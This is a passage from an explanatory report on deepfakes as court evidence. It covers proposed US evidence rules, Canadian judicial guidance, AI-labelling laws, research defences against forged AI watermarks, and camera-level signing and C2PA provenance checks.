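The main argument against a new rule is that few of these disputes have reached the courts. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal trial and bankruptcy judges in January 2026. Of the 931 who replied, only 15 said that a litigant had challenged a recording or photograph in their court as a deepfake, and ten of those had seen it happen once.

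Among judges who had never faced a challenge, 82% already say they would require the challenger to make an initial showing. Of the 679 who described that showing, 42% would want some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, 35% would accept a reasoned argument and only 3% would ask for expert evidence. By those standards, a result from Google's checker would probably be enough to open an inquiry in many courtrooms.

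Judges who had faced such a challenge were less consistent. Eight had required an initial showing and nine had not, though these counts include two judges who skipped the question about whether they had faced a challenge. Only five of the 15 judges with experience wanted new rules, compared with 55% of those without. This sample is too small to show that experience changes judges' minds, but it is some evidence that those who have handled a challenge found the existing rules workable.

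The law professor Ed Cheng argues that no special rule is needed. If deepfakes become common, he expects jurors to trust recordings less and rely more on the witness who presents them, much as they already do with other testimony. Capra replies that fakes would fool many jurors before that happened, and that jurors would then distrust genuine videos as well as fake ones. Capra is right about the second point. A general loss of trust is what a guilty person would want, and it would especially hurt people whose only evidence is a recording.

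The committee noted in an earlier report, described in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, that courts already expect some proof from litigants who say that someone hacked their social media evidence. Extending that practice to deepfakes would get most of the benefit of the draft's first step without a new rule. But it would not raise the standard for the proponent once the challenger had produced evidence, which Capra considers the more important change.

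### Where the proposals stand

Neither Rule 901(c) nor Rule 707 is in force. At its May 2026 meeting, the committee decided that a deepfake amendment was not warranted for now and kept Rule 901(c) as a draft to use if the problem grows. In June the body that oversees the committee sent Rule 707 back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether either rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

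That month OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could make it harder for US courts to establish whether recordings are genuine (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence*, 2026). But by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Rule 901(c) could not have taken effect before December 2028, even if the committee had released it for public comment in May.

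### Canada's guidance for judges

Canada has moved faster by advising judges on how to apply existing law. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, by the lawyer Kyla Lee (2026), describes new, non-binding guidance in which the Council recognises that parties may raise a "deepfake defence" against genuine evidence. A challenger needs specific grounds, such as unexplained edits, a missing original or a reason for somebody to fabricate the recording. The Council cites R. v. Medow, a 2025 case in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

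The guidance is more explicit about detectors than the American drafts are. Judges should treat a detector's result as an aid, not as proof, and a party who relies on one should bring expert evidence about the detector's method and error rates. The Council also distinguishes the file from its content, since storage logs can show that nobody changed a video after it was saved, but not that the scene was real to begin with.

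It would be sensible for US judges to adopt the Council's approach to detectors now, since it needs no new rule. Ontario may adopt formal rules. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that the province's draft civil rules cover deepfakes and that their text was due in November.

### Do labelling laws forbid a false AI label?

The most direct protection outside court is a law against putting a false AI mark on genuine content, and China has one. The EU and California have concentrated on ensuring that AI content is marked, and the main US federal bill targets people who tamper with existing records.

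| Law | Start date | False AI mark on genuine content | Removing a true AI mark | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Forbidden if malicious or harmful to others' rights | Forbidden if malicious | Set by other laws |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | No general ban | No general ban | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
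| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 for AI providers | No general ban | Large platforms may not knowingly strip records, from 2027 | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |
| US COPIED Act | Not law | Probably only if it damages an existing record | Forbidden if it furthers a deceptive commercial practice | Federal, state and private lawsuits |

Article 10 of China's measures forbids anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the required labels, and from supplying tools for doing so. It also forbids using improper labelling to harm others' lawful rights and interests. The ban on forgery might conceivably cover only labels on AI content, but the clause on improper labelling seems to fit a false label on a genuine photograph. A photographer whose picture was mislabelled by a faulty detector would also have to rely on that clause, because an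 honest mistake would not be malicious.

Other parts of the same measures could help a false label spread. Chinese platforms have to check a file's metadata for an AI label and, if they find one, tell the public that the content is AI-generated. If they find only other traces of AI, they label the content as suspected of being AI-generated. Someone who planted a convincing AI label in a genuine video's metadata could therefore get a platform to present the video as AI-generated rather than only suspected. The measures leave punishment to officials applying other laws, and those officials may do little to help a person whose genuine video embarrasses them.

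Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. People who use AI to make deepfakes must also disclose it. Neither duty covers a third party who falsely marks a genuine photograph as AI-generated. The accompanying code of practice is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements, so it can't bind a forger who hasn't signed it.

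The Act may still reduce false attributions in two ways. First, it exempts AI tools from the marking duty when they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied, so a company need not mark a photograph for a minor touch-up, though it is free to do so. Second, the Act requires marking methods to be effective, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. A regulator could argue that a watermark is not reliable if outsiders can easily copy it onto real photographs, which would put pressure on the company that designed the mark rather than on the person who forged it.

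California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These companies must embed hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and offer the public a free tool for detecting them. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, set the August 2026 start date and added duties for large platforms from January 2027 and for camera makers from January 2028. Camera makers must let people attach a record of the device and time to what they capture. This should eventually help honest photographers more than the rest of the law does.

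The California law sets no maximum error rate for the detection tools. Companies must collect feedback on how well their tools work, so a photographer whose picture gets a false reading will be able to complain, but the law gives her no right to a correction. It also doesn't penalise a member of the public who adds a false AI mark.

The COPIED Act, which US senators introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would forbid people from knowingly removing, altering, tampering with or disabling provenance information to further an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. Adding a forged watermark to a photograph with no signed record wouldn't obviously break that rule, because there would be nothing to tamper with. If a camera had signed the photograph, the watermark would invalidate the signature, and the case for a violation would be much stronger. But someone who added the watermark to protect a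 politician might argue that no commercial practice was involved.

General law covers some of what these statutes miss. A litigant who knowingly gives a judge a forged watermark reading submits fabricated evidence and risks the same kind of punishment as the plaintiffs in Mendones. A photographer falsely accused of faking a picture may be able to sue for defamation, though she would first have to identify the accuser, who may have posted anonymously on X.

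## What would prevent or expose a forged AI mark?

Few laws punish putting a false AI mark on a real photograph, so for now protection has to come mainly from the people who design the marks and run the checkers. Most of the defences they have proposed are still research prototypes. These defences deal almost entirely with forged marks and do little about true marks that mislead.

### Signing a description of the picture

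A mark is harder to copy if it depends on the picture it marks. Google tries to do this in SynthID through training. *MetaSeal* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a digital signature instead.

When a company or an artist marks a picture, a captioning program writes a short description of it. The owner signs the description with a secret key and puts the description and signature in a QR code, which a neural network hides in the pixels. To check a picture, a program runs the same network backwards, reads the QR code and tests the signature with the owner's public key, which can confirm signatures but not make them.

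Nobody can sign a description of a new photograph without the secret key. A forger could copy a signed description from another image, and the signature would still be valid, but the description would be of the wrong picture. If the hidden description is of a dog on a beach and the photograph shows a police shooting, the mark was copied from another image.

That only works if the checker compares the description with the picture. Zhou and colleagues treat the comparison as a supplement, and their formal test accepts any valid signature. They rely partly on keeping the hiding network secret, because a code hidden with a different network came out unreadable. They show two attempted forgeries failing this way but give no success rate. Making the comparison compulsory would be safer.

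The secrecy also weakens the claim that anyone can verify a mark. Anyone with the QR code can test the signature, but the same network hides and extracts the code. The owner would therefore have to run the network as a closed service, and the public would depend on that service to extract the code.

A single wrong bit invalidates a signature, so it tolerates much less damage than an ordinary watermark. The QR code's error correction repairs some damage, and the signature covers a description of the picture rather than every pixel. Every signature passed on unaltered pictures. But checks were reliable only at JPEG quality settings above about 84, and they began to fail when someone brightened a picture by more than about 10%. Many disputed photographs have been altered more than this while being shared on social media.

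A more detailed description would match fewer other pictures, but it needs a denser QR code, and the denser code that Zhou and colleagues tried survived edits less well. The signature alone takes 512 bits, but SynthID-O can carry only 136 bits in a picture of the same size, so Google couldn't simply add such a signature to its existing watermark.

Zhou and colleagues accept this fragility because, they argue, a lost mark merely leaves a picture without a known source, while a forged one can get an innocent company or artist blamed. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect reputations, but it works poorly for people trying to catch AI fakes, who need the mark to survive ordinary compression.

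### Marks that expose a forgery

When an ordinary detector rejects a forged watermark, it usually reports no watermark, as it would for any photograph. *Reject and Report* argues that a detector should also report attempted forgeries. Learning that the mark belongs to another picture would help a falsely accused photographer far more than learning that no mark was found.

The system it proposes, Tripwire-WM, builds on watermarks such as PRC that sit in an image generator's starting noise. The noise is a long list of random numbers, each with a sign (plus or minus) and a size. PRC uses only the signs, and Tripwire-WM adds a 128-bit summary of what the picture shows, stored in the sizes. Because the summary must describe a picture that doesn't exist yet, the system generates a draft, summarises it, writes the summary into the sizes and then generates the final picture.

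To store a bit, it either leaves a size a alone or replaces it with

Flip(a) = F⁻¹(1 − F(a))

Here F(a) is the share of random sizes that fall below a. A size larger than 90% of the others becomes one larger than 10%, and vice versa. If the bits are secretly scrambled, the overall spread of sizes stays exactly the same, so it reveals nothing about the summary.

The detector recovers the starting noise from a picture, reads the stored summary and compares it with a fresh summary of the picture. It then gives one of four verdicts. "Watermarked" means the mark is there and the summaries agree, and "unwatermarked" means the detector found no mark. "Forged" means the mark is there but belongs to other content, or somebody seems to have replaced the sizes. "Unverified" means the picture is too damaged for the detector to read the summary.

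The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover forgery. *Reject and Report* proves that people without the key can't efficiently tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, provided the underlying watermark already has that property. It also limits one cause of false alarms. Under a simple model of random errors, the chance of reading a wrong summary as a valid one is at most

8 × 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 4.8 × 10⁻⁷

The evidence that forgeries fail comes from experiments. In the rows for forgeries on AI pictures, the forger had the owner's image generator but not its secrets.

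| What the detector examined | Accepted as watermarked | Reported as forged |
|---|---|---|
| Marked AI pictures, unaltered | 99.0–99.6% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Marked AI pictures, after blurring, compression and similar changes | 85.5–99.1% | 0.2–1.0% |
| New AI pictures with a forged mark, everyday captions | 1.4–1.8% | 93.9–94.3% |
| New AI pictures with a forged mark, prompts written for image generators | 11.3–13.4% | 78.3–81.9% |
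| Existing photographs with a forged mark | 0% | 98–100% |

The last row shows the kind of forgery that matters to a photographer. The researchers tried 100 such forgeries in each of eight set-ups, and the detector accepted none. This is encouraging, although the system's designers ran the tests themselves.

An earlier detector from Lee and colleagues did much worse in the same experiments. It measures how much the recovered noise differs from the noise the generator should have used. With everyday captions, it caught only 19.7–24.0% of the new AI pictures with forged marks when the forger had the owner's generator. It also flagged 96.8–98.0% of genuine images that the researchers had blurred.

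"Genuine" here means AI pictures with a true watermark, not photographs. An alert on one of them wrongly suggests that its AI mark is forged, so someone who had posted a blurred AI fake could use the alert to pass it off as real. Lee and colleagues' other detector rarely raised false alarms, but it caught at most 21.3% of the same forgeries. Both detectors need a reference copy of the noise, which the researchers had to rebuild from the key, so these results may understate how well the detectors work.

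Tripwire-WM roughly doubles the time it takes to make a picture, from 3 to 6 seconds on the graphics chip used in the tests. Checking a picture takes about 20 seconds. Voss (2026) reports in *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* that Google's detector handles more than a million requests a day. A million 20-second checks a day would keep about 230 of these chips running around the clock. Google could afford that, but a small company might not be able to.

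A more serious limitation is that the summary is coarse: it distinguishes a dog from a cat but not one dog from another. A forgery showing the same scene with a different individual would therefore pass, and in a news photograph the dispute may be entirely about who the person is. The program that writes the summaries must also stay secret. When the researchers assumed it had leaked, up to 82.6% of forgeries designed to defeat it got through, although an additional check stopped them all.

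Google couldn't easily add this defence to SynthID, which marks pictures after the generator has finished. Gowal and colleagues chose that design so that one watermark could cover all of Google's present and future image models.

### More keys and limits on queries

Many forgers learn a watermark by studying a large number of marked examples. In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025) propose a defense in which an AI company marks each output with one of several secret keys, chosen at random. A forger who learns from these outputs tends to reproduce traces of several keys. The detector accepts a mark only if it finds exactly one key, and treats two or more as a sign of forgery.

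Suppose there are r keys and a forgery sets off each one independently with probability p. The chance that exactly one registers is

r × p × (1 − p)^(r − 1) ≤ (1 − 1/r)^(r − 1)

With four keys, the theoretical upper limit on a forger's success rate is 42%. Adding more keys never brings it below about 37%, so the guarantee is weak even when its assumptions hold. Four keys did better in tests, cutting the success rate for forged harmful text from 64–87% to 15–26% against one type of attack, and to 6% or less against another. In a small study of images, the success rate fell from 100% to 2%.

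Using several keys has modest drawbacks. The detector missed up to 3% of true marks, compared with none when it used one key, and it had to test every key each time. Text pasted together from several AI answers can also set off two keys, so Aremu and colleagues recommend flagging such text for review rather than calling it a forgery.

However, when the researchers told an attacker which key had marked each of many samples, up to 65% of forgeries succeeded. The defence also gives no extra protection if an attacker can forge a watermark from a single marked picture, and that kind of forgery is probably the greater danger for one incriminating photograph.

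Aremu and colleagues assume that the forger can't query the detector, as does *Reject and Report*. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, go further and define a secure watermark as one that only authorised people can add or verify. Young and colleagues warn of "oracle attacks", in which someone uses a detector's answers to learn how to defeat it. They want companies to adopt safeguards such as multiple watermarks or unique keys before opening a detector to the public.

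*Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google's detector is already open to the public and reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, so people no longer have to try each company's checker. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google bars bulk queries and deletes uploads after returning a result, but keeps a "media signature" for 24 hours. The signature might help Google notice someone submitting many near-identical copies, though that is a guess about its purpose.

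Closing the detector to the public again would make forgery harder, but it would also hurt people with genuine evidence. Lead Stories found the fault that made Gemini repeat its first verdict only because outsiders could test the tool with files of known origin. A photographer who faces a false reading needs to be able to do the same. The best compromise is probably for Google to give the public a simple answer, with strict limits on queries, and give vetted investigators more detailed results. The effectiveness of those limits would depend on how well Google could recognise one person using several accounts.

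### Could a company show that its model never made a file?

When a checker finds a company's mark on a photograph, the company could also look for a matching fingerprint in its records. Gowal and colleagues explored combining the two checks, so that a picture would count as Google's only if it had the right hidden message and matched a stored fingerprint. A real photograph with a forged mark would usually fail the second check.

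"We have no record of this picture" is a weaker statement than "our model didn't make it". Suppose the records cover 95% of a company's outputs, and a search finds 98% of the pictures that are in them. The company will then find no match for about 7% of the pictures it really made:

1 − 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.07

If a search also finds no match for 99% of photographs with forged marks, a failed search favours forgery by 0.99 / 0.07, or about 14 to 1. In the earlier example, when one in ten disputed genuine pictures carried a forged mark, the mark alone favoured AI origin by 9 to 1, so a failed search would slightly more than cancel it. But if the company deletes its records after a month and the picture is a year old, the search provides no evidence either way.

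Storing fingerprints costs money, and the more a company stores, the more likely a false match becomes. With 100 billion stored fingerprints, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a false match per comparison would give an unrelated photograph about a 10% chance of matching something. Gowal and colleagues therefore expect companies to keep fingerprints only for a limited time. Each company that uses SynthID would also have to search its own records, because Google can't confirm what OpenAI's tools produced.

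A fingerprint reveals less than a stored picture, but if the company links it to an account, anyone who can demand a search may learn who made or edited the file. Keeping the uploaded originals would be more useful, because they could show what a genuine photograph looked like before an AI edit, but it would also be more dangerous. If an activist used the tool to blur a protester's face, the unblurred picture could remain on the company's server.

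A company whose tool made a damaging fake has a reason to say that it has no record of it. It may also say nothing, as Google eventually did about the contradictory readings that The Intercept received. A company could regularly publish a hash of its whole log of outputs, which would expose later deletions, and let an independent auditor search the log in disputed cases. The auditor still couldn't find an output that the company had never logged.

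Young and colleagues don't think fingerprints can support high-confidence public results, partly because of these scaling problems, but they consider fingerprints useful to human investigators in high-risk cases. A lawsuit that depends on one marked photograph is such a case. A search of the company's records, with a sworn statement about what they cover, would help a judge much more than another screenshot from the public checker.

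### Text marks that anyone can check

Detecting an ordinary text watermark requires the secret key, so the public has to rely on the company or someone the company trusts. A publicly verifiable mark uses a signature instead. *Reject and Report* cites one such scheme, by Fairoze and colleagues, among the defences against forged text. The company signs one stretch of text, and the model chooses the words that follow so that they encode the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can use that key to sign something new.

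This would protect strongly against someone who writes hate speech and blames it on an AI company. It would also expose a few altered words in an otherwise genuine AI answer, if they fell within the signed part. A watermark called Bileve reports text as tampered with when the watermark is present but the signature check fails. However, Bileve's method of choosing words changes what the model would otherwise have written, which may affect quality.

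A signature embedded in the wording of a text may not fit in a short statement or message. If each word could carry one bit, a 512-bit signature like MetaSeal's would take more than 500 words, and predictable passages would need more because the model has little choice about the next word. Paraphrasing would also destroy the signature. Young and colleagues point out that C2PA's signed metadata works only for text in formats that can hold it, such as PDFs and Office documents.

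Claude's watermark is not publicly verifiable, so people must trust Anthropic's checker. A public key would let them confirm a result independently, but a witness's statement translated by Claude would still test positive.

### True marks on genuine pictures

A real photograph that AI has sharpened raises the same problem. Better protection against forgery would make the photograph's AI mark harder to dispute, because the photographer could no longer plausibly say that someone had planted it.

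Showing which parts of an image carry the mark may help a little. Voss reports that Google's detector can identify the watermarked regions of a partly edited image. This would expose a trivial edit if the editing tool marked only the part it changed, but not if it marked the whole picture.

| Defence | Genuine content falsely marked as AI | AI content passed off as genuine | In use? | Genuine image that an AI tool really edited |
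|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed description (MetaSeal) | Resists copied marks if the checker compares the description with the picture | Little help, since ordinary edits can destroy the mark | Research | Mark is valid and may still mislead |
| Forgery-reporting mark (Tripwire-WM) | Rejects and usually reports forged marks | Helps only while the mark survives | Research | No help, since the mark is true |
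| Several secret keys | Resists forgers who learn from many examples, but not from one picture | No added protection | Research | No help |
| Limits on detector queries | Slow down forgers who need many answers | Slow down people testing whether they have removed a mark | Yes, at Google | No help from the limits; a display of marked regions might |
| Company's records of outputs | Can support a claim that a mark is forged | Can identify a stored AI picture even after it loses its mark | Google has explored it | Could show the original, if the company kept it |
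| Publicly verifiable text mark | Resists invented or altered text blamed on a company | Little help, since paraphrasing removes the mark | Research | Does not apply to images; a translated document would still test positive |

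## How can a genuine recording be shown to be genuine?

A photographer who proves that someone forged the AI mark on her picture has removed one reason to doubt it, but the picture could still be an unmarked fake. To show that it is genuine, she needs positive evidence, which she can create when she takes the picture by using a camera that signs its images. Otherwise she has to gather evidence afterwards from the original file, other people's footage and the physical details of the scene.

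### Signing at the moment of capture

A camera's signature is only as trustworthy as the protection of its secret key and of the pixels before they are signed. Lynch and Hanna (2025) explain in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that Google's Pixel 10 protects each key by creating it inside the Titan M2, a separate security chip that resists attempts to extract its contents. Before Google issues a certificate for the key, its servers check evidence from the hardware that the phone is real, it started up with an approved version of Android, and the request came from the genuine camera app. The servers can also check how recently the phone received security patches.

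C2PA currently has two assurance levels for products that sign. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains that a higher level means more confidence that a product signs only what its makers intended. An individual phone can receive a lower level than the highest its model can achieve. Pixel Camera has reached level 2, the higher of the two. Even so, Buchanan produced an AI image that a checker accepted as an unedited Pixel photograph, and Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that the security depends on keeping the app and operating system patched.

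C2PA keeps a list of certificate authorities and another of trusted timestamping services. The International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for the news industry, keeps a C2PA-compatible list of verified news publishers, according to Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media*. A publisher's signature is often more useful than a camera's in a dispute, because a reader can ask the publisher how it got the picture.

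Apple signs pictures earlier than Google does. Apple (2026) argues that if a phone signs the finished picture, anyone who has compromised the phone's software could alter the picture before it is signed, or feed false pixels into the connection from the sensor. Apple Reference Image, which arrived in September 2026 on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, therefore has the sensor sign the picture. The photographer has to switch the feature on, and the sensor then restarts in a mode that prevents its own software from changing the pixels.

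Sam Gregory of WITNESS, whom Apple briefed before the launch, adds in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026) that each sensor generates its key on the production line and never releases the secret half. He calls the system the most reliable yet for ensuring that a photograph shows reality.

Apple calls the raw sensor data a "digital negative" because it must be processed before it can be viewed as a picture. If the photographer wants to develop it, the phone uploads it to Apple's servers, which check the sensor's signature, do the minimum processing needed and sign the result. Apple says nobody, including Apple, can see the pictures on those servers, and that outside experts can examine the software that develops them.

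| | Pixel 10 | iPhone 18 Pro with Reference Image |
|---|---|---|
| When it signs | Every JPEG photograph | Only when the photographer switches it on |
| What it signs | The finished picture | The raw sensor data; Apple's servers then sign the developed copy |
| Where the device keeps its key | A security chip | The image sensor |
| Evidence of the time | A protected clock in the phone | An earliest and a latest possible time from Apple's timestamp service |
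| Whose signature viewers see | A certificate that the phone uses once | Apple's, identical for every photographer |

Young and colleagues listed the Leica M11-P, the Canon EOS R1 and R5 Mark II, and the Nikon Z6III as dedicated cameras that supported C2PA in early 2026. Nikon's service was still suspended in August, though, after the flaw that let a camera sign an AI image. Young and colleagues don't think a conventional offline camera can support a high-confidence result. They want manufacturers to build in secure enclaves, which are protected areas of the hardware where the rest of the device can't interfere with the signing. Expensive press cameras may already have something similar, but Young and colleagues don't expect it in a cheap point-and-shoot.

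According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), developers objected that someone could photograph a fake image on a screen, and the sensor would correctly sign the resulting picture. Apple also checks for fraud with a private AI model that scores whether the raw data looks physically right for its sensors. Gregory notes that specialist capture apps have long looked for photographs of screens, but that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether Apple's check does.

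So a politician shown in a signed photograph could still claim that it is a photograph of a screen. I expect this claim would be harder to sustain than "AI made it", because a second photograph from another angle would refute it.

### Later edits and the date

When someone edits a signed photograph in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds a new manifest that lists the photograph as its "parent". If the person pastes in part of another picture, the program lists that picture as a "component". The program also checks each file when adding it and records the result, so a later viewer can see whether the edit began with a validly signed camera photograph.

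Apple objects that a failure anywhere in such a chain can mislead a viewer who cannot detect it. Its own system keeps the developed Reference Image beside the ordinary photograph, which the owner can edit freely, and lets people compare the two. The comparison is good evidence of what an edit changed, but it can compromise privacy, because a bystander removed from the ordinary photograph remains in the Reference Image. The phone also deletes the negative 30 days after developing it unless the photographer saves it, which matters to photographers who expect a court case.

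A Google Photos rule could make older genuine pictures easier to discredit. According to Lynch and Hanna, the app adds Content Credentials after any edit to a JPEG that already has them, but a picture without them gets its first record only when someone edits it with AI. A photograph from an older phone may therefore have no signed history except a note that AI changed it.

The date can matter as much as the edits. Apple's system brackets the time of capture, t, between two times:

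t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂

The phone fetches a signed token from Apple's timestamp service every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. The photograph's signed data includes that token, so the signed photograph can't be older than t₁, the time the token was issued. After the capture, the phone fetches a second token, issued at t₂, which shows that the photograph existed by then. A record like this would have disproved the claim that the Tehran crowd photograph dated from 2020.

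The bracket widens when the phone is offline. If a government shuts down the internet for two weeks, a photograph taken in that period may have a two-week bracket. That would refute a claim that the photograph is years old but wouldn't establish which night it shows. The Pixel 10 instead has a protected clock that its owner can't change and that keeps running offline while the phone is on. This gives a single time even during a shutdown, but the viewer has to trust the clock.

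Timestamps also determine how long a signature remains useful. A photograph may not reach court for years, and the signer's certificate may expire before then. According to C2PA, a checker can test a signature at any later date if a trusted timestamp shows that the certificate was valid at the time of signing. Someone who signed offline can add a timestamp later, but only before the certificate expires. If they wait too long, the record may no longer pass.

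Under European standards for electronic signatures, a timestamp combined with evidence that the certificate had not been revoked is suitable for long-term archives. Gregory says Apple built its signature to stay secure for decades, though nobody has been able to test that yet.

### One photograph and two routes

A signed photograph still has to reach the viewer with its evidence intact. Young and colleagues listed 60 combinations of results from three checks, with three possible results for the manifest, five for the watermark and five for the fingerprint. Twenty of these combinations give high confidence. In 16 of them, the file has a valid manifest attached, and confidence is high whatever the other two checks find. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or doesn't match the file, but a watermark leads to a stored manifest that does match.

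The watermark in this scheme is an identification number that points to a record, and it does not necessarily mean that AI was involved. Ordinary cameras do not add this watermark, but a newspaper can. Suppose it receives a signed photograph of a police officer striking a protester. The newspaper's server adds a watermark, signs a new manifest that lists the camera's version as the parent, and stores a fingerprint and a copy of the manifest.

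| What happens to the photograph | Attached manifest | Watermark | Fingerprint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reader downloads the newspaper's file | Matches | Not needed | Not needed | Valid, high confidence |
| A website strips the manifest but changes nothing else | Missing | Leads to a stored manifest that matches | Not needed | Match, high confidence |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Missing | Leads to a stored manifest that doesn't match | Similar to the stored one | Modified, low confidence |
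| Someone compresses the screenshot until the watermark is unreadable | Missing | Unreadable | Similar to the stored one | Modified, lowest confidence |
| Further changes defeat the fingerprint too | Missing | Unreadable | No match | Cannot be determined |

Neither route works for the screenshot because it is a new file with a different hash, even if a person can't see any difference. The low rating is justified, because a fingerprint often stays the same after a small change that alters a picture's meaning. In an interview with the *Columbia Journalism Review*, summarised in *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), the verification expert Henk van Ess describes "hybrid AI" images in which everything is authentic except one detail. That detail might be the badge on a soldier's uniform, and replacing it could easily leave the fingerprint unchanged.

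An investigator can still use the screenshot to find the original file. Its watermark or fingerprint identifies the newspaper's record, and the newspaper can supply the file, which passes verification. C2PA has standardised how a program uses a watermark or fingerprint to look up a stored manifest, but different organisations run the stores, and C2PA's members are still testing ways to find the right store.

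High confidence doesn't mean that the newspaper's statements about the file are true. Young and colleagues will vouch for such statements when their own company both generated and signed the file online, but a newspaper can't vouch for statements about an event it didn't witness.

A shared store of manifests could help when someone takes a camera photograph and signs it again with a record falsely stating that AI made it. Young and colleagues suggest that if the photographer had stored the original manifest, an investigator could recover it with its earlier date. They present this as a future possibility, and it would protect only photographers whose cameras or publishers had signed the picture first.

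### What a blank result means

Young and colleagues advise public checkers to show only high-confidence results. A checker that did this would show no result for the screenshot of the police officer, an AI fake from a tool that adds no marks, or a genuine video from an old phone. Young and colleagues expect most files to get no result until C2PA is more common.

Lynch and Hanna cite research on the "implied truth effect", in which labelling only AI content leads people to assume wrongly that unlabelled content isn't AI. Google addresses this by dividing media into files with verifiable proof of how they were made and files without it. That avoids the original mistake but may lead people to make the opposite one and assume that a picture without proof is fake.

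WITNESS called this "Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide" in the title of a 2025 post. Young and colleagues cite the post when they discuss people who film atrocities without access to formal provenance tools. Young and colleagues expect viewers to become more sceptical of unsigned content as signed content spreads, and suggest that checkers may then want to say openly that they can't establish where a file came from. That message would be better than showing nothing, provided it also made clear that most genuine files get the same result.

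How much a missing record should count against a picture depends on how common records are:

odds that it is genuine, given no record = odds before the check × (1 − s) / (1 − f)

Suppose practically no fakes have a valid record. If 2% of genuine pictures have one, a missing record multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by 0.98, which barely changes them. If 90% have one, a missing record multiplies the odds by 0.1, so odds of 20 to 1 that a picture is genuine fall to 2 to 1.

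The right value of s is the one for people in the photographer's position. In a rich country where nearly everyone had a new phone, missing credentials might one day be suspicious. In a town where 2% of phones sign pictures, their absence should barely weaken a witness's evidence, but a viewer who applied the rich country's figure would underrate it about tenfold. A person she had filmed committing a crime could encourage that mistake by asking why her video has no credentials.

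Such denial is older than generative AI. Gregory writes that WITNESS and the Guardian Project, a group that develops privacy software, began building capture tools about fifteen years ago because people were dismissing real footage from places like Syria as falsified. They argued then for an "eyewitness mode" on every camera. Apple's version comes only on its most expensive new phones, so for now it will do little for the people WITNESS had in mind.

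### Signing without being identified

Some witnesses could sign their recordings but have good reason not to. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) gives the example of a photographer who documents human rights abuses and fears retaliation from a hostile government. She wants viewers to know that she works for a news agency such as AFP, but not who she is. The agency may also not want to know which of its photographers took the picture, so that nobody can compel it to reveal her name.

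The certificates that C2PA uses make this difficult, because the authority that issued a certificate can always recognise it. Christian Paquin, a cryptographer at Microsoft, compares four ways around the problem:

| Method | Can viewers tell that two files have the same signer? | Can the issuer trace the signer? | Does it work with C2PA today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate the signer makes herself and reuses | Yes | There is no issuer | Yes |
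| A new certificate for every file | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unlinkable signatures | No | No | No |
| A zero-knowledge proof about an ordinary certificate | No | No | Partly: current checkers can't read the result |

A self-made certificate suits an artist with a lasting pseudonym, but it can't show that the photographer works for AFP. With unlinkable signatures, an issuer signs a credential listing facts about the holder, such as her name and employer. The holder then derives a new proof for each file that reveals only the facts she chooses. A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it. With this method, the photographer signs normally, then replaces the identifying parts of the record with a proof that a trusted authority had certified her and that the file hasn't changed. Paquin has built prototypes of both methods and thinks the zero-knowledge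 one is especially promising because it needs no new system for issuing keys.

The Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for every picture. Lynch and Hanna promise that nobody, including Google, can use the credentials to link a person's pictures, but according to Paquin's comparison, the issuer, in this case Google, can trace each certificate. They disagree mostly about what protects the user. Google doesn't ask for an account when it issues a certificate, and its policy is not to log details that could identify someone, such as internet addresses. These measures do protect users, but they depend on Google following its policy, and a frightened witness may prefer a method that would work even if Google didn't.

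Apple puts the same signature on every Reference Image, so the public can't link two pictures to the same phone. But Apple's announcement, as quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026), says the company can revoke either a single photograph or all photographs from one sensor, so some part of the system must be able to link a sensor to its pictures. Apple says it can revoke fraudulent pictures without exposing the photographer. According to InfoQ, developers who objected to the system pointed out that this anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

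No signature method can hide identifying details in the recording itself. A video shot from a high window may lead the police to the flat, and a voice behind the camera may identify the person filming. Anonymity also weakens a recording as evidence, because the court can't find the person who filmed it and question them.

### Checking a recording that has no credentials

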